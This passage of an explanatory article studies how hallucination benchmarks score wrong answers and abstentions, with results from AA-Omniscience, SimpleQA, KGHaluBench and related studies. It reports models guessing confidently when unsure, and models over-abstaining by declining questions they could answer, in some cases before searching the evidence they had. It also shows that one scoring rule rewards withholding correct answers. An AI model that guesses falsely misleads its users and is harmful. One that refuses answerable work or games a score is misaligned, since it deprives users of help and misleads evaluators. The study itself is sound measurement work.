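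Poor calibration may also contribute. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested answered too often even when the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points. Earlier training that rewarded guessing could have caused this overconfidence, but there are other possible causes.

Kalai and colleagues argue that some questions will remain unanswerable however good models become, for example because the information was never public. Scoring by accuracy would continue to reward guessing on those questions, even if better models needed to guess less often overall.

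Some tests may not need to penalize wrong answers. If a model proposes a faulty fix for a program, automatic checks can often catch the fault before anyone relies on it, and the failed attempt may still help a programmer. The case for a penalty is stronger when the user cannot quickly check the answer.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is one of the tests that penalize errors. Jackson and colleagues launched it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and revised or removed ambiguous ones. Jackson and colleagues also tested models from the same family, so the wording of the questions could have favoured those models.

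Jackson and colleagues tried the questions on leading models to make sure the questions were difficult enough. Error rates are therefore likely to be higher on the test than on everyday questions, and a limit of 10% selective error would be harder to meet on the test. An organisation that wants to use such a limit for its release threshold would have to check it against the questions its users ask.

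The models have no web search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to prefer an admission of ignorance to a wrong answer, but does not specify how much better an admission is. Under the net score, a model does best by answering when its chance of being right is above 50%. A model that answered only when it was 80% sure would be following the prompt, but it would score lower because it skipped questions it had a 50% to 80% chance of getting right.

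In the first results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus had 36% accuracy but the highest net score, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health, so a law firm choosing between models would learn more from the law questions than from the overall score.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the error penalty, which would lower the answer threshold to one third. A model that answered every question and got half right would score 25 instead of 0, while one that declined every question would still score 0.

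### A ranking reversal in April 2026

By April 2026, the best models scored much higher, but the most accurate one did not have the best net score. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, and an AA hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In Jackson and colleagues' ranking, Gemini led with a net score of 33, followed by Claude with 26 and GPT-5.5 with 20.

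A model's accuracy follows from its net score and AA hallucination rate:

accuracy = (net score + rate) / (1 + rate).

For Claude Opus 4.7, this formula gives (0.26 + 0.36) / 1.36, or about 46%. The accuracy figures for Claude and Gemini in the table below come from the same formula.

| Model | Accuracy | AA hallucination rate | Wrong answers per question asked | Net score | Penalty above which the score is negative |
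|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 50% | 22% | 33 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% | 26 | 2.3 |

*GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news article from DeepLearning.AI, gives Claude's rate to two decimal places (36.18%). By that figure, GPT-5.5 got about 11.3 more questions right per hundred than Claude and about 17.3 more wrong. The two models tie when the penalty *L* is 11.3/17.3, or about 0.65, which corresponds to an answer threshold of about 40%. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Claude only when *L* is below the tie point. Because the other published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the tie could fall between about 0.6 and 0.75.

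Gemini overtakes GPT-5.5 at a penalty *L* of about 0.1, because its accuracy is nearly as high and it makes far fewer errors. Claude does not overtake Gemini until *L* reaches about 3.6, where both models score below zero and using no model would be better. An organisation that judged the three by their penalized scores on this test would therefore never have reason to choose Claude, although Claude had the lowest AA hallucination rate. This could change if a different prompt or an added filter made the models abstain more often.

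A model can also raise its net score without getting better at choosing when to abstain. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-5.4, and Artificial Analysis attributes most of the gain to greater knowledge and only a little to a lower AA hallucination rate.

### Results on the revised test

The current version, AA-Omniscience v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had made public. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, so a lower score on v1.1 does not mean a model has become worse.

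Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on v1.1, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon but makes more errors, and their net scores are equal when *L* is about 0.54. Claude Fable 5.1's score falls below zero when *L* exceeds about 3.1, and Gemini 4 Carbon's does when *L* exceeds about 13. At *L* = 9, which corresponds to an answer threshold of 90%, using Gemini 4 Carbon would still be better than using no model.

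Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest AA hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. That rate alone does not show how many questions it answered correctly, but the net scores set an upper limit. Argon is not among the top three, so its net score can be no higher than about 46, the score of Claude Fable 5.1 in third place. With a hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is therefore at most about 49%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least about half of the questions.

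Whether Argon is a better choice than Carbon depends on Argon's exact accuracy as well as the penalty *L*. With *L* = 1, Carbon has the higher score. With *L* = 9, Argon would overtake Carbon because it makes so few errors, but only if its accuracy were above roughly 40%.

### Accuracy and hallucination rate in a composite index

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its nine-test Intelligence Index, but without the net score. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the AA hallucination rate makes up 5%. On a 100-point scale, Model A would earn 7.0 points from these two parts and Model B about 10.8, so Model B would score higher on them despite its lower accuracy.

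This rule has no fixed answer threshold, because the value of one more answer depends on the model's other results. A model with Model B's results benefits from answering another question if its chance of being right is above about 64%, which is stricter than the 50% threshold that the net score implies.

The rule can reward a model for withholding a right answer. Suppose Model A declined ten of the questions it answered correctly. Its accuracy would fall from 70% to 69%, and its AA hallucination rate would fall from 100% to 96.8%, because the ten abstentions would join the 300 errors in the denominator. Its contribution to the index would rise from 7.00 to 7.06 points. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer avoids this problem, because replacing a right answer with an abstention always lowers the score.

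## Whether models abstain on the right questions

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model responds by declining the right questions. To do this, the model must be able to decline questions, decline more often when the stated penalty is higher, and decline the questions it would otherwise get wrong. It can have one of these abilities without the others. A model that declined a random 30% of questions, whatever the penalty, would abstain often, but its remaining answers would be no more reliable.

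### Risk–coverage curves

The developer of Model A created Model B by withholding Model A's 300 least certain answers, which lowered the selective error. Withholding more or fewer answers would give other combinations of coverage and error. A risk–coverage curve plots the selective error, or risk, at each level of coverage. If the confidence ranking is good, the error falls as coverage shrinks.

If the developer withheld 300 answers at random instead, about 90 of them would be wrong. The other 210 wrong answers would remain among the 700 shown, so selective error would still be 30%. But wrong answers as a share of all questions asked would fall from 30% to 21%, which could look like progress.

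*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares methods only at equal coverage, meaning that each answers the same share of questions. In its hypothetical example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of all questions asked, the first gets far fewer wrong (0.05% against 8%) but also answers far fewer correctly (about 5% against 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to decline, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

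At equal coverage, a method can have a lower selective error because it gets more questions right to begin with or because it is better at picking out wrong answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an identity, which simplifies to

selective error = (*r* − *g* − (1 − *c*) × *d*) / *c*.

Here *r* is the original model's error rate when it answers every question, *g* is the net share of questions the method changes from wrong to right, *c* is coverage, and *d* is the share of declined questions the original model would have got wrong. For Model B, *r* is 0.30, *g* is zero because the filter changes no answers, *c* is 0.70, and *d* is 250/300. The result is 0.05/0.70, or 7.1%.

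### Frontier models with a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested whether leading models abstain more when the prompt states the scoring rule. In February 2026, they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The open-rubric prompts specified a credit for abstaining equivalent to an error penalty *L* of 0, 1, 3 or 9, while the ordinary prompts included no scoring rule.

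The paper also tests a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. When the prompt gives no credit for abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers instead.

| Model | Consistency check | No stated rule, *L* = 0 | No stated rule, *L* = 1 | Stated rule, *L* = 0 | Stated rule, *L* = 1 |
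|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | No | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | No | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

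The score at *L* = 0 is accuracy, and subtracting the score at *L* = 1 gives the share of wrong answers. With no stated rule, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, and the other three models lost accuracy too. With a stated rule, the check raised every score. Part of this difference comes from the change of method at *L* = 0, where the models chose between two answers and never had to abstain.

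Stating the rule also helped without the check. At *L* = 1, it raised every model's score, Grok 4's the most. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the stated threshold rose, but they still did not abstain enough. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a system that never answered would have beaten them. At *L* = 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

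The consistency check could improve scores more than stating a penalty does. Gemini 3 Pro with the check would score about 0.3 at *L* = 3, based on its shares of right and wrong answers under the ordinary prompt, which mentioned no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 would still score about −0.3, because 20% of its responses were wrong even with the check. The check needs three calls to the model for each question. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

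### Abstention that ignores the threshold

A model may abstain more under a stated rule because of the prompt's wording rather than the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the two effects in four small open models (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three successive training stages. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The prompts followed Kalai and colleagues' wording and told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below *t*. Half added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the 12 versions abstained, on average, over 500 short factual questions.

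| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At *t* = 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9, which raises the error penalty from 1 to 9, lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

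With the line, abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise, but it also did not rise without the line, where it had plenty of room. Four other models abstained on 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and a higher threshold added at most 3.4 points to any model's rate.

A model that abstains on nearly every question could still be following the rule if it puts its chance of being right below 50% on each of them. The final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, as if it put its chance that low on all 483. When Moon made it answer those questions, it got 32% right, so by abstaining it had missed roughly 155 right answers.

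A model that follows the rule should not decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, the 12 versions did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. The phrasing of the rule mattered more than the number in it. At *t* = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and a line that permitted abstention without stating a threshold produced 55%.

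This might happen because models estimate their chance of being correct poorly, so Moon supplied that probability. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct and asked whether to give that answer under the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without any question or answer. Tulu 3's and SmolLM3's choices also depended on the models' own estimates, so the test does not fully isolate how those two use the threshold.

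Moon's study is a single-author preprint, and it provides little direct evidence about frontier models because its largest models have 32 billion parameters. Kalai and colleagues' four models did abstain more as the threshold rose. On a similar set of questions, Moon's four final models also scored lower at *t* = 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by abstaining on every question, but none abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. Size may help, since in three model families the larger model responded more to the threshold when Moon supplied the probability. But Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which responded well in that test, barely changed how often they declined ordinary questions.

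Earlier studies that Moon reviews also found that models adjust their abstention only partly, at best. In a study by Kumaran and colleagues, large models abstained more as the threshold in the prompt rose, but GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. RiskEval found almost no change in abstention across penalties.

### Payoffs, confidence and norms in one prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention with a fuller prompt. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, lists the payoffs for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway, which showed how many errors it had avoided by abstaining and how many right answers it had given up.

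One experiment set one payoff at a time to an extreme value. The results below are for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a test with many questions about little-known subjects. The second column gives the answer threshold that follows from the payoffs.

| Payoff for right / wrong / abstain | Implied answer threshold | Would-be errors declined | Right answers kept | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48.1% | 90.0% | 41.8% |
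| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40.0% | 94.2% | 44.5% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47.4% | 90.6% | 42.5% |
| +1 / −1 / +40 | Never answer | 77.6% | 67.7% | 28.5% |

Making the error penalty a hundred times larger had almost no effect, although it should have stopped nearly all answers. A large reward for abstaining had a much stronger effect. But even when an abstention earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1, so that abstaining always scored higher, GPT-5 mini answered two thirds of the questions it would have got right.

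This seems to conflict with Moon's results, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording is a reward for abstaining, and raising it changed little. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward matters more than its size. The table only partly fits that, since size did matter when the reward became enormous.

Zong and colleagues mainly compared their full prompt with a simpler method that ranks answers by the model's stated confidence and withholds the lowest. They matched the two methods for coverage and scored each by the share of would-be errors declined plus the share of right answers kept, minus one. The full prompt scored 28.7% higher on average across three models. Its score was 78% higher for Llama-3-8B, an older small model, 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and 8% lower for GPT-5 mini.

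The announced payoffs in that comparison were +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for declining, so the models should have answered only when at least 70% sure. Gemini was right on 68% of the questions it answered, GPT-5 mini on 64% and Llama on 48%. All three would have scored higher by declining every question, as would Kalai and colleagues' models at the higher penalties.

The prompt did avoid the excessive abstention seen with plainer instructions. When the researchers told each model only to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, Gemini answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 0.2%. Asking for a confidence figure seems to help prevent excessive abstention. When the researchers removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and it became worse at choosing which ones to decline.

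### A threshold outside the model

A developer can instead use a separate component to withhold every answer with a confidence score below a threshold *t*. Raising *t* then cannot increase coverage.

One common score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Another, semantic entropy, measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. A third comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activity. Abdaljalil and colleagues take their score from a program that checks scientific claims against the evidence.

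Raw scores are often too high, so the developer recalibrates them on questions with known answers. If answers with a raw score of 0.95 are right 70% of the time, the system treats 0.95 as 0.70. Moon applied a threshold to recalibrated P(True) in the 12 small models and compared this method with the line that mentions the option to abstain.

| *t* | Coverage, added line | Coverage, external threshold | Answers right, added line | Answers right, external threshold |
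|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

The external threshold made coverage vary with *t*. At *t* = 0.5, it scored higher than the added line for all 12 versions because it gave many more answers that were likely enough to be right. At 0.75, the difference was not distinguishable from zero, and at 0.9, both methods scored about the same as abstaining on every question, on the scale that gives credit for abstaining. When Moon compared the two at equal coverage, P(True) was not clearly better at choosing which questions to answer. Its advantage at 0.5 probably came from answering more of them.

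An external threshold depends on the quality of its score. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested a self-check score much like P(True) on multiple-choice questions. A standard measure of such a score is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the self-check reached 89% on this measure for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, against 56% for a baseline that used the average probability of the words in the answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same model's self-check reached only 67%. TinyLlama's reached 36%, which means it tended to give higher scores to wrong answers. A model that has learned a misconception may repeat it when checking its own answer. These results come from a single-author study of small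 models.

Training a separate component to check answers can improve the score. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a selector on 8,000 of its answers, each marked right or wrong. They compared it with a filter based on recalibrated P(True) on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, using thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. Averaged over both thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%.

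The selector met both thresholds. At 0.65, the two methods had nearly equal coverage, each answering about 40% of the questions, and the selector had the lower selective error (16.2% against 23.0%). At 0.85, the selector still answered 20.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 11.3%, while the P(True) filter answered only two of the 2,000 questions.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also train the model to decide when to abstain. TruthRL, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and shifts towards those that earn more reward. A right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, as in the net score.

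Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with external thresholds on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. At equal coverage, TruthRL had an average selective error of 26.9%, against 31.3% for the original models with a threshold based on semantic entropy. But TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. Of the questions it declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined under the external threshold. TruthRL's error was lower because the training had also improved its answers.

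The researchers then trained the same models for accuracy alone and afterwards applied an external threshold to a probe's confidence score. At TruthRL's coverage, this combination had an average selective error of 26.0%. Compared with three versions of TruthRL that used different abstention rewards, its error was 1.5 percentage points lower on average and lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. All of the average gain came from Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, the combination was slightly worse than TruthRL.

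Two other training methods did worse than the original models with a semantic-entropy threshold at the same coverage. R-Tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" from examples, had an average selective error of 29.0%, compared with 23.6% for the original models. UCPO, another reinforcement-learning method, had an error of 32.0%, compared with 24.6%.

Trained abstention is also hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which imply that a model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. Coverage should therefore have differed a great deal, but in eight of nine cases it varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen.

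Part of the difficulty comes from how reinforcement learning compares responses. Terven and colleagues sampled eight responses to each question and scored each one by how far its reward exceeded the average of the others. If all eight are answers, changing the threshold shifts every reward by the same amount, so the comparison cancels out the change and the model learns nothing about the penalty for errors. If all eight are abstentions, every reward is zero, and the model gets no signal to start answering again. Training can therefore collapse into constant abstention. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Che and colleagues that traces the collapse to this loss of learning signal, and doubt that adjusting the rewards can fully prevent it.

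Terven and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning variants three times each, but the results were inconclusive, and no change to the method gave a consistent gain. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage fell by 2.0 points in a variant whose training reward depended on the threshold and by 2.2 points in one whose reward did not. The training runs were short, so more training might have given clearer results. Even so, the 12 runs took about 24 hours of computing, compared with under two hours for three selectors.

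Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested other values. A lower threshold should allow more answers, but the model answered 17% of questions at *t* = 0.3 and 31% at *t* = 0.5. Moon then trained another version on four thresholds, and it answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

At *t* = 0.75, both versions declined almost all questions, but they answered about 93% of them when Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words". A release test with one fixed prompt would not reveal this change, even though users often ask for short replies.

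Training may still work despite these failures. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which scored higher than it would have by abstaining on every question, at a threshold it had not seen in training, although Moon trained that model only once. Moon also cites a study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained for a single fixed penalty for wrong answers did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high. That could suit an organisation that has one use for the model and has settled how heavily to penalise errors, but it would have to retrain the model if the penalty changed.

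### New types of question

Methods that work on one set of questions can fail on another. Terven and colleagues fitted their selector on TriviaQA and then applied it unchanged to 500 questions from NQ-Open, which come from real web searches. At a threshold of 0.65, which allows an error rate of at most 35%, 45.7% of its answers were wrong. At 0.85, which allows 15%, the figure was 33.8%. On average, the selector scored better than the P(True) filter but worse than abstaining on every question.

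Some of those errors were valid answers that the automatic grading had rejected. A partial human review, with labels proposed by ChatGPT, brought the selector's average score close to zero but did not show that the selector was better than declining every question.

Moon found a similar problem with recalibrated P(True). With TriviaQA used for recalibration and PopQA for the test, the external threshold answered 29% of questions at *t* = 0.75 and scored lower than it would have by answering none. With the datasets swapped, it was too cautious but still scored well at *t* = 0.5. This is probably because PopQA is harder, so the same raw score corresponds to a lower chance of being right. An organisation that calibrates on easy public questions could likewise set a threshold that lets the model answer too often when users ask about obscure drugs or minor court rulings.

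Recalibrating on an organisation's own questions requires graded examples. For the final OLMo 3 model at *t* = 0.75, Moon's external threshold scored lower than always abstaining with 100 labelled questions and higher with 200. Increasing the number to 2,540 improved the score little. These are estimates for one small model, and a statistical guarantee on the error rate may need more examples. If the questions later change in subject or difficulty, the organisation would have to collect new examples and recalibrate.

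## Whether a model should be allowed to abstain

A release test can accept "I don't know" or mark it as a failure, and a system in use can offer the option or withhold it. The case for allowing abstention has four premises:

1. A model cannot answer some questions from its training or the documents it has.
2. If it has to answer one of these anyway, the answer is a guess.
3. The user cannot tell the guess from knowledge.
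4. A person or a better source can answer the question if the model declines it.

If all four premises are true, abstaining replaces an error the user would have missed with a question someone else can answer. Evidence supports each premise, but whether the last three hold depends heavily on the setting.

### Questions the model cannot answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) has more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer or assume something false. Others depend on personal opinion, on events after the model's training, on details missing from the context, or on what the user meant. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give the dog. The vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but the owner does not state the dog's weight.

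A model may also lack a fact that people know. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, and gave 27 models only older pages from the game's wiki. One question asks how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is four, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist, and Llama 3.3 70B, which was given no pages in that run, invented a figure of eight.

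Allowing a model to abstain does not ensure that it will. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a test of eleven models on multiple-choice questions with the right option deleted. Although the instructions allowed the models to choose none of the options, the models picked a wrong one between 12% and 97.5% of the time, depending on the model.

Training a model to reason step by step can make it less likely to abstain when it should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the versions they were built from and found that abstention on unanswerable questions fell by 24% on average. Most of their models date from 2024, but Thakur and colleagues found a similar effect in newer ones. When the models were given no documents, turning on reasoning lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became claims that the item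 in the question did not exist, and the result changes under a more lenient rule that counts such claims as abstentions. When the models were given documents, the effect varied from model to model.

Training may remove part of the trade-off between accuracy and abstention. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that raised abstention in small models while preserving their accuracy on answerable questions.

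### Whether a forced answer is only a guess

Forced answers are usually less reliable than voluntary ones, but the size of the gap varies between models. About 10% of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses on SimpleQA were right, compared with 32% for a small open model that Moon tested.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to describe people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from the database Wikidata. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave a description that matched the subject 38.8% of the time. Llama declined 31.2% of the questions and gave a mismatched description for 30.0%, while Gemma declined 2.5% and gave a mismatched description for 58.7%. Gemma's extra answers seem to have been nearly all wrong, although the two models may not have known the same subjects.

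A model that uses tools can also search for more evidence before answering or abstaining. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about land change in satellite images and allows "insufficient evidence" as a response to each question. On questions that require recognising features in the images, three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra) abstained in 30% to 43% of runs. They typically made two or three tool calls before abstaining, mostly without opening an image, and five to ten before answering.

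The three models declined 19, 25 and 28 of these questions every time, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 6, 12 and 15 of those, respectively, correctly every time. The evidence was therefore available for at least three in ten of the questions that each model always declined. The OpenAI models may not have been able to interpret it, but they often declined before trying. A developer could require a minimum search before the model may abstain, which would be less drastic than banning abstention.

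### Whether the user can tell

Users sometimes have clues that a reply is wrong. A player who has just seen copper horse armour in the game will know that Qwen3 is wrong to deny it exists, and a programmer can run a program to see whether it works. But Thakur and colleagues point out that an automated agent that uses the reply as input may not detect the problem.

Errors are harder to spot when most of the reply is correct. Robertson and colleagues asked for three specific facts about each subject. Among the larger commercial models, about 40% of responses that described the right subject had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. A user who recognised the rest of the description would have little reason to doubt it.

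A model could help users by stating its doubts, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite final answer. If a system showed a well-calibrated probability beside each answer, users could decide which answers to trust, and the case for abstention would be weaker. That is hard to achieve at present because of the overconfidence found in earlier tests.

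### Who answers the declined questions

When a model declines a question at a law firm, the user can ask a colleague, but someone using a free chatbot at night may have nobody to ask and be left with a web search or no answer. Robertson and colleagues suggest that a model that declines should tell users how to find reliable information themselves, which they call constructive abstention.

Even where staff are available, abstention moves work to them. Suppose it takes three minutes to check an answer and ten minutes to find one from scratch. If the model answers, staff spend three minutes on the check and another ten if the answer is wrong. If it declines, they spend ten. With a probability *p* of being right, an answer saves time when

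3 + 10 × (1 − *p*) < 10,

which means when *p* is above 30%. In general, the cut-off is the checking time divided by the time needed to find the answer.

Staff would spend 100 hours on 1,000 questions with Model A, which answers everything and gets 300 wrong. They would spend about 93 hours with Model B, which declines 300 questions and gets 50 wrong. With Model B, they would spend 50 hours researching the declined questions, but 15 fewer hours checking answers and about 42 fewer hours redoing wrong ones.

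This calculation assumes that staff check every answer and catch every error. If they check nothing, Model B takes 50 hours of staff time and Model A takes none, but Model A leaves 250 more errors in the finished work. The extra workload is therefore a strong objection to abstention only if those errors do little harm or there are too few staff to handle the declined questions.

### Abstention can hide a lack of knowledge

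A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth of 36 in the first AA-Omniscience results. A weaker model can also outrank a stronger one by declining more questions. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models, subtracting one point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o got 38.2% of questions right and 60.8% wrong, for a score of −22.6. Claude 3 Haiku got only 5.1% right but scored higher, at −14.5, because it declined three quarters of the questions and got just 19.6% wrong.

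Ravikumar replies that the ranking is correct as a guide for deciding whether to use a model. All eight models scored below zero, so an organisation for which that penalty was right should have used none of them. But he accepts that a leaderboard topped by a system that never answers is useless for comparing capability.

Publishing the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined solves much of this problem. A tester can also run the questions a second time with abstention forbidden, even if the released model will be allowed to abstain. This measures the model's ability to answer correctly separately from its tendency to abstain.

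Ravikumar also recommends excluding safety refusals from the count. A model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may be able to answer correctly, so the refusal doesn't show whether the model can identify questions it can't answer.

### Measuring over-abstention

Over-abstention means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. High abstention rates suggest it but do not prove it. In KGHaluBench, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.9% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 49.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.4%. Robertson and colleagues regard these rates as excessive, but they did not make the models answer the declined questions. However, when GPT-oss-20B did answer, half of its descriptions did not match the subject, so by that measure it should have declined more often.

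Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, 2026) tried to separate useful abstention from a general tendency to decline to answer. They gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each in two versions. One version had the right answer, three wrong answers and an option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
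|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. According to Wilcox and colleagues' other figures, GPT-6 Astra chose the right answer about 34% of the time when it was present. If Astra had abstained on those questions once the right answer was removed, its abstention rate would have risen by about 34 points, but it rose by 11. Some of its right answers may have been lucky guesses, which would explain part of the gap.

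Wilcox and colleagues call every abstention in the first version false, because a right option was available. That label is too harsh when a model lacked the knowledge to answer. On that version, Astra was right about nine times out of ten when it chose an option, and it got only about 3% of all the questions wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol got about 58% right and 42% wrong. The two models tie at an error penalty *L* of about 0.6, and Astra scores higher when the penalty is larger. Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answers marked as right could be wrong.

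Astra's results are less favourable on the satellite questions. On the 41 recognition questions that required a map, Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Out of every 100 runs, Astra therefore gave about 41 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 72 right and 20 wrong for GPT-6 Sol. Astra scores higher only if the penalty *L* is above about 1.6, which corresponds to an answer threshold of 61%, so whether a model abstains too much depends partly on the penalty.

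Over-abstention is also far from universal. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models they tested were usually right to abstain when they did, and more often erred by failing to abstain.

### Unequal coverage between languages

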